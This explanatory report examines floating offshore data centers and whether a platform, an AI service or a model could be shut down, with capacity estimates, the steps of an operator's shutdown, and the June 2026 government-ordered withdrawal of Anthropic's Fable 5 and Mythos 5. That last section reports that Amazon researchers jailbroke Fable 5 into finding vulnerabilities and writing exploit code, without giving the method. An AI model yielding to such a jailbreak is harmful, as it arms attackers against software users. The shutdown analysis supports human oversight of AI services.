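# Switching off a floating offshore data center when hundreds of millions of people depend on AI

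## What a floating data center is and what switching it off could mean

A floating data center is a set of computers on a hull, barge or buoy, moored or free to drift, that a company uses itself or hires out. Several companies plan to run artificial intelligence (AI) in such centers. Some would make their own electricity far from land and reach users only by satellite. This raises the question of whether an operator or a public authority could switch one off, and whether they could still do so once hundreds of millions of people relied on its AI.

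It seems that somebody can always unplug a computer, but also that nobody can switch off something everyone needs, because too many people would suffer. Both could be true here, since one floating data center might be easy to stop while the AI it helps to run is very hard to give up. People depend on a system when losing it would do serious harm because no substitute is ready, and they depend on a product far more often than on the particular machine behind it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the goal is to stop the data center or the AI.

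### Three meanings of "switched off"

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called the model weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. When someone types a question, chips combine it with the weights to produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Inference doesn't change the weights, so identical copies of the model can run in many buildings and serve different people at the same time. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

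In a platform shutdown, the computers on one floating structure, the platform, stop running. Suppose a company runs a translation model on a buoy in the Pacific and sends a command that powers down the chips. The buoy stays afloat and may keep generating electricity, but it computes nothing. Whether any customer notices depends on the company's other equipment. Large online services commonly have failover, an automatic transfer of requests from a stopped site to a running one. With enough spare capacity elsewhere, the translations would keep arriving.

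In a service shutdown, users can no longer reach an AI product, wherever its computers are. For example, the same company might close its translation app and refuse every request from outside. All its customers would lose the app at once, whether their requests had gone to the buoy or to a warehouse in Ohio. The chips on the buoy could still work perfectly, and somebody else could be using them.

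A model shutdown is the most demanding of the three because every copy of the model must stop running. If the company had published the weights of its translation model and a university had downloaded them to its own server, the university's copy could keep running after the company closed the app. A model shutdown would have to stop that copy too, along with any held by customers, cloud providers or thieves.

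None of these causes another by itself. A company can retire a model but keep its app open by putting an older model behind it, or close the app and leave the platform running. Stopping one platform ends a service only if that platform was the sole site or the remaining sites cannot carry the load. An order to "switch it off" can therefore be carried out without solving the problem that prompted it. For example, stopping one buoy does very little about a dangerous model, and retiring a model does not help with a buoy adrift in a shipping lane.

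The order must also be addressed to someone, and there may be several candidates: the platform owner, which has the hull and the chips; the operator, which runs the AI service on them; and the developer, which trained the model. In the most advanced American plan, for a river in Texas, one company would build the structure, another would run the facility, and a large cloud provider would rent it, perhaps to run models that yet another company had trained. Panthalassa, an Oregon startup that builds wave-powered buoys, plans instead to sell tokens from its own hardware on spot markets, so it would be both owner and operator.

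### What exists so far

No large floating data center is operating, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026), a December report based on a Bloomberg interview with the shipbuilder. The working examples are small or sit on the seabed.

Seabed data centers came before floating ones. In 2018, Microsoft's research project Natick put 864 servers on the seafloor near Scotland's Orkney Islands, with a cable to shore. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) reports that the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable machines on land over two years, but that Microsoft ended the project in 2024 and built no more of them. China took the idea further with an underwater center off Shanghai, which began full commercial operation in May 2026. The company HiCloud runs it largely on offshore wind power,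 and Mediasat gives its capacity as 24 megawatts (MW). Both projects used fixed installations connected by cable, closer to buildings than to ships.

PierNext's *Marine data centers* describes a floating center that Nautilus Data Technologies installed at Stockton, California, in 2022. ServerNews' *NetworkOcean запустила в заливе Сан-Франциско плавучий ЦОД с питанием от солнечных панелей*, a Russian trade report, covers two other floating projects. The French startup Denv-R has had a 200-kilowatt (kW) unit on the Loire since 2024, and the startup NetworkOcean ran a customer's AI job in San Francisco Bay on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, with power from a 20 kW floating solar array. Near Yokohama, a test with servers in shipping containers on a solar-powered platform continues until March 2027. These projects show that servers can work afloat, but they took place in rivers, harbors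 and bays, so they provide little evidence about the open ocean.

Singapore's project is the furthest along of the larger ones. The infrastructure company Keppel began building a four-story floating data center there in 2026 and expects to open it in 2028, as Kshetri notes.

### Barges near the shore

The biggest designs are barges that stay close to land. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has nearly finished the basic design of the Texas facility, which could have two 50 MW units. It would lie near a riverbank and draw power from the local grid. The pilot would be beside an existing gas-fired power plant in Houston, according to TechRadar's *Samsung wants to bring a floating data center to Texas*. The best-known "offshore" data center would therefore be on sheltered inland water, which Samsung chose to reduce the risk from hurricanes.

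It also exists only as a design. Mousterian (2026), the Dallas developer that would operate the facility, announced in August that it had signed an engineering contract with Samsung, with a construction contract to follow. PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas* reported in December that the construction contract depends on a lease with the tenant. Samsung aims to have floating data centers on the market by the second quarter of 2028.

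The 50 MW design comes in more than one version, and the version affects how someone could stop it. Maruccia's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* describes a model that can run on power from the mainland or generate its own. To generate power on board, Samsung has considered fuel cells that run on liquefied natural gas, as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* reports, and, in the longer term, small nuclear reactors. An electricity supplier on land could cut off a barge on the Houston grid, but a barge with its own fuel cells would have some days or weeks of reserve if its fuel supplier stopped deliveries.

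Seatrium, a Singaporean offshore engineering firm, has a concept for a 30 MW floating data center that generates its own power, with six 5 MW modules on a barge without engines, moored at a jetty. Bureau Veritas announced in *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* that it had given the concept approval in principle. Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and checks designs against them. Its approval means that the concept looks feasible under those standards. It is not a customer order or a permit to moor the barge. Two other societies, the American Bureau of Shipping and Lloyd's Register, have given Samsung's design the same kind of approval.

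Atomarine, a startup from the Y Combinator program, is at an earlier stage. Its website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, describes barges of 75 to 100 MW in coastal waters, up to six in a row, illustrated with computer renderings. A separate vessel alongside would supply the power, at first from natural gas and later from a marine reactor. The company promotes this separation as a way to change the energy source without touching the computers. It also means that the ship supplying the electricity could sail away.

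### Computers inside floating wind turbines

Aikido Technologies, a San Francisco company, wants to put computers into the base of a floating wind turbine. The base has three legs, partly filled with fresh water to keep it upright, and is held to the seabed by chains and anchors. According to Tom's Hardware's *US startup plans to build data centers inside ocean-based wind turbines* (2026), each leg has room for a 3 to 4 MW data hall in its upper part, and pumps bring the water below it up to the chips and back down, where the cold sea outside the steel carries off the heat. Aikido's chief executive, Sam Kanner, says the data center sits inside the floating structure and above the water, correcting some coverage that put the servers in a submerged pod (Opheim, *Aikido to Realize World-First AI-Wind Hybrid at METCentre*).

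According to Aikido (2026), the full-size version would have 10 to 12 MW of computing, a turbine of 15 to 18 MW or more, and a battery. The turbine and battery would power it for most operating hours, and a grid connection to land would supply the rest, mainly in summer. The company hopes to start its first commercial project, off the United Kingdom, in 2028.

Before that, Aikido intends to deploy a 100 kW test unit, about a hundredth of the planned size, at a Norwegian test site for offshore wind. TechRepublic's *The Ocean May Be the Next Home for AI Data Centers* reports that the unit's data would travel through a fiber-optic cable on the seabed. Aikido promised the unit for 2026, but no report of its deployment had appeared by early December.

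### Wave-powered nodes

Panthalassa's design is the least like a data center on land, and it is the main reason the question of switching off matters. The company builds tall steel buoys, which it calls nodes, with no anchor, power cable or data cable. A tug tows each node out to sea lying flat. The node then flips upright, so that a bulb at the top floats above a long tube. As the hull rises and falls with the swell, seawater climbs the tube into a pressurized reservoir in the bulb. The water then runs down through a turbine, which drives a generator, and returns to the tube. The chips sit in a sealed compartment that the ocean cools.

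The same bobbing motion also propels the node. A shape near the bottom of the hull pushes water backwards with each bob, so the node always creeps forward and needs only steering. In an interview in Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas*, the chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson, compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner that can be steered but not stopped. The node can travel to its working area, stay in the region and return "under command". His remark about stopping applied to the hull, not the computers. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a report by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, operators will be able to control the platforms remotely.

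The power supply would be steady if the company's figures hold. Sheldon-Coulson said a battery would usually cover two to four hours of computing, and the computers would have full power about 99 to 99.8 percent of the time. In the calmest stretches of the southern summer, they might drop to half power for half a day without shutting down. These figures come from simulations using eleven years of weather data for the best wave regions, mostly in the Southern Hemisphere, rather than from a working fleet.

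Panthalassa has so far put only prototypes in the water. It tested Ocean-1 in 2021, and Ocean-2 and a model named Wavehopper in 2024 (Panthalassa, 2026). Together, these tests covered power generation, navigation and onboard computing. The next prototype, Ocean-3, is 170 feet long, generates about 30 kW and carries AI chips.

Accounts differ on whether Ocean 3 has been to sea. The most detailed, Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the vessel arriving by tug and barge at Everett, Washington, for final checks before it moves offshore. Turoczy (2026), in *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*, linked to the Journal's report on December 3, which dates the report to about that time. Inc. Russia wrote at about the same time that Panthalassa had begun deploying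 the unit. The two accounts agree if "deploying" includes the trip to Everett, and the Journal's deserves more weight because it names a port and a remaining step. In the first days of December 2026, Ocean 3 was complete and on its way but had not started work at sea.

Ocean 4, the first commercial product, is to follow in 2027 with about 200 kW. Panthalassa raised $140 million in May and another $250 million by December. In November it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, which KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes as a move from building one node at a time to an assembly line. Matching the power of one 50 MW Samsung barge would take 250 Ocean 4 nodes or nearly 1,700 Ocean 3 nodes. Panthalassa's product is therefore a fleet, and a platform shutdown of a single node would hardly reduce the fleet's total power.

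The Scottish company Mocean Energy plans something similar under the name Blue Core. Each unit would combine wave power, solar panels and batteries to supply 500 kW to 1 MW. It would communicate with land by satellite and, unlike Panthalassa's nodes, stay moored. The trade magazine Offshore reports that Mocean wants to deliver a demonstrator and start early commercial deployments from 2030. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mocean's earlier machine produced about 10 kW, a fiftieth of Blue Core's lower target, in a 13-month sea trial that ended in 2024. Solar panels would supply part of the difference.

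The table compares the designs as they stood in early December 2026. A dash marks a point that the sources in the last column do not settle.

| Design | Stage | Power source | Data link | Anchored or moored | Crew and servicing | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Heavy Industries, two 50 MW units in Texas | Drawing; no construction order | Local grid | From shore | Yes, near a riverbank | Crew: —; Mousterian would operate the facility | Mediasat, Mousterian |
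| Seatrium, 30 MW | Drawing; approval in principle | Generation on board | — | Yes, at a jetty | — | Offshore, Bureau Veritas |
| Atomarine, 75–100 MW per barge | Drawing | Gas-fired vessel alongside, later a reactor | Connection to shore | Yes | — | Atomarine |
| Aikido test unit, 100 kW | Test in preparation; due off Norway in 2026 | Wind turbine | Fiber-optic cable | Yes | — | TechRepublic |
| Aikido full-size platform, 10–12 MW | Drawing; first project planned for 2028 | Wind turbine, battery and grid | — | Yes, with chains | Staff aboard for days at a time; vessels from the offshore wind and oil industries | Aikido, Tom's Hardware |
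| Panthalassa Ocean 3, about 30 kW | Test unit, complete; final checks in port | Waves | Satellite | No | No crew; steers itself and can return under command | Hindustan Times, Latitude Media |
| Panthalassa Ocean 4, about 200 kW | Planned for 2027 | Waves | Satellite | No | As Ocean 3 | Hindustan Times, Panthalassa |
| Mocean Blue Core, 500 kW–1 MW | Drawing; first deployments from 2030 | Waves, solar panels and battery | Satellite | Yes | Crew: —; single units come out for repair or new chips | Offshore, TechSpot |

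The larger platforms depend more on land. Those big enough to matter individually would sit close to shore, and the Texas pair would take both power and data from land. The platforms that need only a satellite connection from land are hundreds of times smaller. That could change, since Mocean talks of clusters of up to 100 MW and Panthalassa of fleets built in factories around the world, but neither company has a commercial unit in the water.

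### Why companies are going to sea

The shortage developers mention most is permission to connect to the electricity grid. Atomarine puts the wait for a connection at four to seven years, while new chips take months to install. Atomarine is selling a way around the wait, so its figure deserves some caution, but the situation in Texas supports the general complaint. The Texas grid operator is reviewing requests for more than 474 gigawatts of new connections, which Governor Greg Abbott says is over five times the state's peak demand. Data centers account for about 90 percent of the requested capacity. TechRadar reports that Abbott has paused new approvals during the review.

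Floating alone does not exempt a data center from that queue. Samsung's Texas barges would need a grid connection like any other data center, and it is unclear whether the state's regulators will treat them differently. Their selling point is speed of construction. Samsung expects to deliver a unit from a Korean shipyard in as little as 12 months, about a year faster than a comparable building in the United States, because workers can fit out the server halls while others prepare the berth. Only designs with their own power supply need no grid connection.

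The next obstacle for those designs is the cable to shore. Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy research institute at the University of Victoria, told the Wall Street Journal that laying cables can drain a project's budget before anyone has shown that the technology works. Because of the cable, most developers of ocean power have stayed near the coast, where the waves are weaker and fishing boats and other users want the same water. Panthalassa chose to use the electricity out at sea and send back only data. Doing without an anchor also avoids permits and the cost of drilling, according to the reprint in Hindustan Times. If no coastal state has licensed a node, it is also harder to determine which legal authority it falls under, which affects who may order it to stop.

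Local opposition is another reason to put data centers offshore. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by Kshetri, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own communities. In Norway, Opheim writes, most proposals for onshore wind farms face local vetoes, so a floating turbine with computers inside avoids opposition to both data centers and wind farms. Mocean's chief executive, Cameron McNatt, says the company's low-lying units "would basically be invisible" from shore.

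A floating data center could also use less energy for cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and land-based centers use a good deal of extra power, and often fresh water, to remove it. Mocean says that cooling can take up to 35 percent of a data center's energy on land and would take about 5 percent in Blue Core. Cho Jin-kyun, a professor of building systems at Hanbat National University in South Korea, estimates more cautiously that good design could cut the electricity floating centers in general use for cooling by more than half. But data centers on the coast can use cold seawater too. One at Sines in Portugal already cools its servers with water from the Atlantic, so cooling alone would not justify putting a data center at sea.

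Salt, storms, marine growth and the price of steel all count against a floating data center. Mike Schroepfer, a former chief technology officer of Meta who has invested in Panthalassa, concedes that "the common wisdom is wave power doesn't work" because it costs too much. Simulations of the hull and a study of the supply chain changed his mind. It remains unknown whether a fleet can compete with data centers on land, and Panthalassa has not published what its electricity or computing costs.

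### Why the drifting nodes suit inference

A satellite connection carries far less data than the fiber inside a data center, which limits what a node can usefully do. To train a large model, thousands of chips each do a share of the calculation, then pool their adjustments to the weights before the next step can begin. Each round can involve as much data as the model itself, which is hundreds of gigabytes for a large one, and training takes a great many rounds. According to Inc. Russia, Panthalassa concentrates on inference because training requires this constant exchange between chips.

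Inference sends little data over the link, since a question and its answer usually amount to a few kilobytes of text. Requests don't have to wait for one another, so nodes hundreds of miles apart can work without exchanging data. The satellite connection adds a short delay, which matters little when the answer takes several seconds to write. Mocean is also planning mainly for inference.

Training and inference overlap. Latitude Media's summary of the Sheldon-Coulson interview lists reinforcement learning, a form of training, among the tasks that suit deep-sea computing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to favor the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so nodes could plausibly do that part at sea and send the results to a center on land that updates the weights. The bandwidth limit applies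 only to designs that rely on satellites, so a 50 MW barge on a fiber cable could train models much as a data center of the same size on land does.

Each node must store a full copy of any model it serves. Downloading the weights for each request over such a low-bandwidth link would take far longer than answering the request, and splitting one model across several drifting nodes would require the same heavy traffic that rules out training. When a node's chips stop, its copy remains in storage on board, and the company that loaded it presumably still has the original on land.

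## How many people one floating data center could serve

A platform's power supply limits how many requests it can answer. Each request uses some energy, measured in watt-hours (Wh), and the platform has only so much to spend in a day:

requests per day = computing power in watts × 24 hours ÷ energy per request in watt-hours

Suppose a short text request takes 0.3 Wh and each person makes ten a day. Panthalassa's wave-powered Ocean 3 node, with 30 kW, could then answer 2.4 million requests a day, enough for 240,000 people. Its Ocean 4 node, with 200 kW, could answer 16 million, enough for 1.6 million people. One 50 MW Samsung barge could answer 4 billion, enough for 400 million people.

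The largest AI services have more users than that. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion a week, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers in November. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and, as of autumn 2025, more than a billion for Meta AI. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones because they include people who open an app once and don't return.

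Daily request totals are harder to find, but usage data from 2025 allow a rough estimate. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) notes that the average consumer ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week that year. At that rate, 1.2 billion people would send about 4.5 billion messages a day, and a single 50 MW barge could answer nearly all of them.

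That result is suspicious. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is 38 times the power of the barge, and about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference. Unless OpenAI wastes most of its chips, the 0.3 Wh figure leaves out most of what they do.

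### Energy per request

A reasonable estimate for a typical short request is 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI reached this figure in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* and called it relatively pessimistic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in the Gemini app, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. The barge could serve 500 million people at Google's figure and about 350 million at OpenAI's. Both figures date from 2025, and Google's sustainability page, though updated for its 2026 environmental report, still relies on a measurement from May 2025.

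Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a newer, higher estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That would reduce the number of people the barge could serve to 200 million. However, the estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which a platform that only runs inference would not have to supply.

The bigger problem is that Google's figure is a median, but the number of requests a platform can serve depends on the mean. Half of all prompts use more energy than the median, and some use far more. If nine out of ten requests take 0.3 Wh each and the tenth takes 5.3 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh but the mean is 0.8 Wh, and the platform has to power all ten.

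Garland and Heneghan modeled this spread across six kinds of work, from ordinary chat to deep problem solving. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean request 0.797 Wh, and the tenth of requests that used the most electricity accounted for 58 percent of the total. At 0.8 Wh per request, the barge could serve 150 million people making ten requests a day. The mean depends on the mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan chose themselves. It would be lower for a service used mostly for chat, since they estimate an average of 0.26 Wh per chat request.

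Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They estimated that a billion queries a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 1.7 if a tenth of them were long. With that share of long queries, the barge could serve about 70 million people. Garland and Heneghan borrowed several assumptions from the Microsoft model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

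### Agents and long tasks

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, so one instruction from a user can set off many requests. Some agents also work without being asked. OpenAI's "dots" stay on all the time and watch a user's email and calendar for changes. OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December.

A long task can use 100 times as much energy as a short question. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a long prompt to o3, an OpenAI model that writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers, uses more than 33 Wh. Garland and Heneghan give a lower average of 5.5 Wh for deep problem solving, but one in twenty of those requests exceeded 20 Wh. If each person ran ten 30 Wh tasks a day, the barge could serve 4 million people, Ocean 4 could serve 16,000, and Ocean 3 could serve 2,400.

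Some office workers already use about that much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates from one month's company-wide total that Meta's employees each consumed about a million output tokens per working day. Its estimates of how fast Nvidia's recent server racks could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, come to about 125,000 output tokens a second per rack for agent-style requests. Each rack draws roughly 135 kW, based on the chip figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A million tokens would therefore take about 300 Wh, the same as ten tasks at 30 Wh, and the barge could support about 4 million such workers.

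The estimate can be checked against OpenAI's total capacity without guessing the mix of tasks. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so it probably had about 850 million at the end of 2025. Dividing half of 1.9 GW among them gives 1.1 watts per user, or 27 Wh a day, compared with 3 Wh in the opening example. The difference covers images, reasoning, agents, idle machines and the work that other businesses send to OpenAI's models. By this measure, the barge could serve about 45 million people.

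| Daily use per person | Energy per person | Ocean 3, 30 kW | Ocean 4, 200 kW | Barge, 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short text requests at 0.3 Wh | 3 Wh | 240,000 | 1.6 million | 400 million |
| 10 mixed requests at 0.8 Wh | 8 Wh | 90,000 | 600,000 | 150 million |
| OpenAI's inference capacity per weekly user, end of 2025 | 27 Wh | 27,000 | 180,000 | 45 million |
| 10 agent tasks at 30 Wh | 300 Wh | 2,400 | 16,000 | 4 million |

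For a general service like ChatGPT, the third row is probably the best guide. Hundreds of millions of people could depend on one barge only if they used it almost entirely for short text. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) mentions concepts for larger platforms of up to 200 MW. At OpenAI's level of use, a 200 MW platform could serve about 180 million people.

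### Peaks, cooling and memory

Several other corrections apply, though most are small by comparison. Oviedo and colleagues assume that cooling and power conversion add 5 to 40 percent to the electricity the computers use. Many published figures already include this overhead. Google's 0.24 Wh, for example, includes both cooling and idle machines, according to Particle.news' *Google Releases Per‑Prompt Footprint for Gemini Text Queries*, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

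Chips also rarely draw their full rated power. Busy servers average about 70 percent of it, so a platform that reserved enough electricity to run every chip at its maximum would use about 35 of its 50 MW. That would cut the figures in the first, second and fourth rows of the table by almost a third.

Peak hours could matter more, because a platform needs enough chips for the busiest part of the day, even though people send fewer requests at night. A provider with users around the world has somewhat steadier traffic than a platform serving only one region. If such a platform's busiest hour brought twice the average traffic, it could serve only half as many people as estimated from the daily total. OpenAI's capacity per user already reflects its peaks, so the third row needs this correction only if the platform's traffic is more uneven than OpenAI's.

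Memory is a constraint mainly for the small nodes. Before chips can answer even one request, they have to hold the whole model and the text of the conversations in progress in fast memory. Garland and Heneghan calculated that four large models, similar in size to leading ones, would need at least 8, 8, 16 and 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips. With their servers, 32 of those chips draw about 41 kW, which is more than Ocean 3 generates, so Ocean 3 could run one of the three smaller models but not the largest. Ocean 4 could power four copies of the largest model, and a 50 MW barge would have room for hundreds of racks.

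The energy per request therefore matters most, since it can change the number of people served a hundredfold, while peaks in demand might halve that number and cooling changes it by less than half. Better chips use less energy per request. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's newer GB200 racks imply that a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output uses less than 0.1 Wh, before cooling and other overheads. A barge that opens in 2028 might serve several times as many people as the table shows, unless each person's use also grows.

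### One platform's share of a large provider

A barge with 45 million users would still be a small part of a leading AI company's computing capacity. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW of capacity this year and aims to double that next year, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. A 50 MW barge would be about 1.4 percent of this year's total. According to Epoch AI, a single campus in Abilene, Texas, had 618 MW running in September, about as much as twelve barges.

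The share of requests that would have to move is larger, because much of a company's computing never reaches customers. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If electricity use is proportional to spending, about 950 MW serves customers, and a barge used only for inference would handle about 5 percent of their requests. The result is the same for OpenAI at the end of 2025, but the share will fall below 2 percent if OpenAI's capacity triples again in 2026, as it did in each of the two years before. One Ocean 4 node would handle about one request in 5,000.

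When a site with a share *s* of the load stops, the remaining sites must take on *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) more work. If the share is 5 percent, the other sites must do 5.3 percent more. Oviedo and colleagues allow about 10 percent for spare machines in a large fleet, which would absorb the loss of a site with up to 9 percent of the load. But their allowance is an illustrative assumption, and real companies may have less. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand consistently exceeds the available computing power, so there might be no spare capacity at a busy hour.

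Even then, Anthropic could replace the barge with chips it uses for research and training, because it runs all its chips as one pool. This would take about 2 percent of the chips that do not serve customers and delay some experiments. The company could also answer some requests with a smaller model or limit heavy users for a while. None of these changes would be instant.

Computing power outside the company could help too. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. The rest is already in use, so a company that needed it quickly would have to outbid someone. This may become harder, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's rough indicators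 of demand grow about tenfold. A loss that other sites could absorb in 2026 might cause a shortage in 2028, even if the barge's share stayed the same.

### When a platform or fleet becomes irreplaceable

A fleet could exceed a provider's reserves even though no single node would. With 950 MW serving customers and a 10 percent reserve, the provider's other sites could absorb the loss of about 86 MW, or 430 Ocean 4 nodes, without drawing on research chips. Losing a few nodes to storms would hardly matter, but losing a larger fleet on the same day, through one order to its operator or one fault in its shared software, would exceed that limit. So would losing two 50 MW barges at the same berth.

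Smaller companies would reach that point much sooner. If a company ran its whole service on one barge, all of its requests would have to move when the barge stopped. A copy of the weights on land would help only if the company could also find suitable chips, and 50 MW of them is a lot to rent at short notice. Its users might switch to a competitor if the competitor had spare capacity and its model could do the same work. A model that ran only on that barge would be harder to replace than an ordinary chatbot if customers had built their own software around it.

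A whole country could be in the same position. At OpenAI's level of use, one 50 MW barge could serve a country with 45 million users. If that country had few data centers of its own, and its laws or poor connections kept people from using foreign ones, stopping the barge would cut off nearly everyone there, even if other countries had plenty of spare chips.

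## Ordering the operator to stop the service

The easiest way to stop an AI service that runs partly at sea is to order its operator to stop it, provided the operator agrees. Nobody then has to find the platform or send a ship. The operator already controls the software that admits users and the software that starts and stops the servers, normally from land.

### The steps of a shutdown

A request to a large AI service first reaches a gateway, a group of computers that checks who sent it and forwards it to a site with free chips. To stop the service, the operator first makes the gateway refuse new requests. Users then see an error message, whichever site would have handled their requests. Stopping only a platform's servers would not stop the service, because failover would send the requests to other sites.

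The operator then has to deal with work in progress. It can let a chat answer finish, since that takes seconds, but an agent may be halfway through a task that lasts hours. The agent often runs on the customer's computer, but it can't choose another action once the gateway blocks its calls to the model. Anything the agent has already started, such as a payment or a program on a rented server, continues. If the agent runs on the operator's servers, the operator has to stop the agent as well.

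A sudden stop can cause damage. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of industrial process plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that staff wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. Similarly, suddenly stopping an agent that is moving a company's records between two databases could leave them half moved. An operator with enough time would let the agent reach a safe stopping point, but in an emergency it might stop the agent immediately and accept an incomplete transfer.

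The operator also revokes the keys that customers' programs use to identify themselves. A program sends its key, a long password, with every request, and canceling the key keeps the program from reaching the service through a connection the operator forgot to close. Agents may also hold keys to a user's email or a company's files. Those keys work until somebody cancels them, and the operator may have to ask another company to do it.

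The operator does not need to reach the platform until this step. It sends one command to end the inference programs and another to set the number of servers to zero. The second is needed because large services commonly use software that restarts failed servers automatically. A barge on a fiber cable would receive the commands at once. A drifting node would receive them by satellite, and they contain less data than most users' questions. If the connection is down, the node isn't getting new requests either, so the commands can wait until the connection returns. Work already on board might continue in the meantime, but the node could not send out the results.

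These commands go to the gateway and the servers, so the operator does not have to rely on the model to switch itself off. The operator also does not have to delete anything. It keeps the weights for an investigation or a later restart, along with the logs of what users asked and what the system did. It would be wise to copy a node's logs to land before powering it down, since nodes can sink.

Finally, the operator confirms that the service has stopped. It can send test requests from outside, check that they fail, and compare the result with the servers' own reports and the chips' power draw. This is the only step where the hull's location makes some difference, because an inspector can drive to a warehouse in Ohio but needs a ship to reach a node in the Southern Ocean. The visit would only check a shutdown that had already happened.

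### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing to a real test came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, both released on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared one underlying model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

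Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Both models were still up when the deadline passed.

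The written order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown calls extending them to AI models, and to access to those models, unprecedented.

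Americans lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The officials seem to have wanted this result. Thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not stay available.

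People outside Anthropic could follow the cutoff as it happened. At 8:50 p.m., Anthropic announced on its status page that it had suspended both models, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud division, which also offered the models, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. According to his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the script got a reply just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59, with instructions to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

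Willison lost access to the model 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. The shutdown itself can have taken very little of that time, since his last successful request and first failed one were a minute apart. Anthropic spent part of the evening arguing with officials, and how it spent the rest is unknown. The model kept answering for more than an hour after the status page announced its suspension, so an authority that needs certainty should test the service directly, as Willison did, rather than rely on the company's notice.

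Anthropic's decision also stopped the models at other companies. Amazon stopped them because Anthropic asked it to. At Netlify, a web-hosting company that offered Fable 5 through its own gateway, customers' requests failed (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). A floating platform that passed requests to Anthropic's servers would have lost the model as Netlify did. If the platform ran the model on its own chips, Anthropic would have had to ask it to stop, as it asked Amazon.

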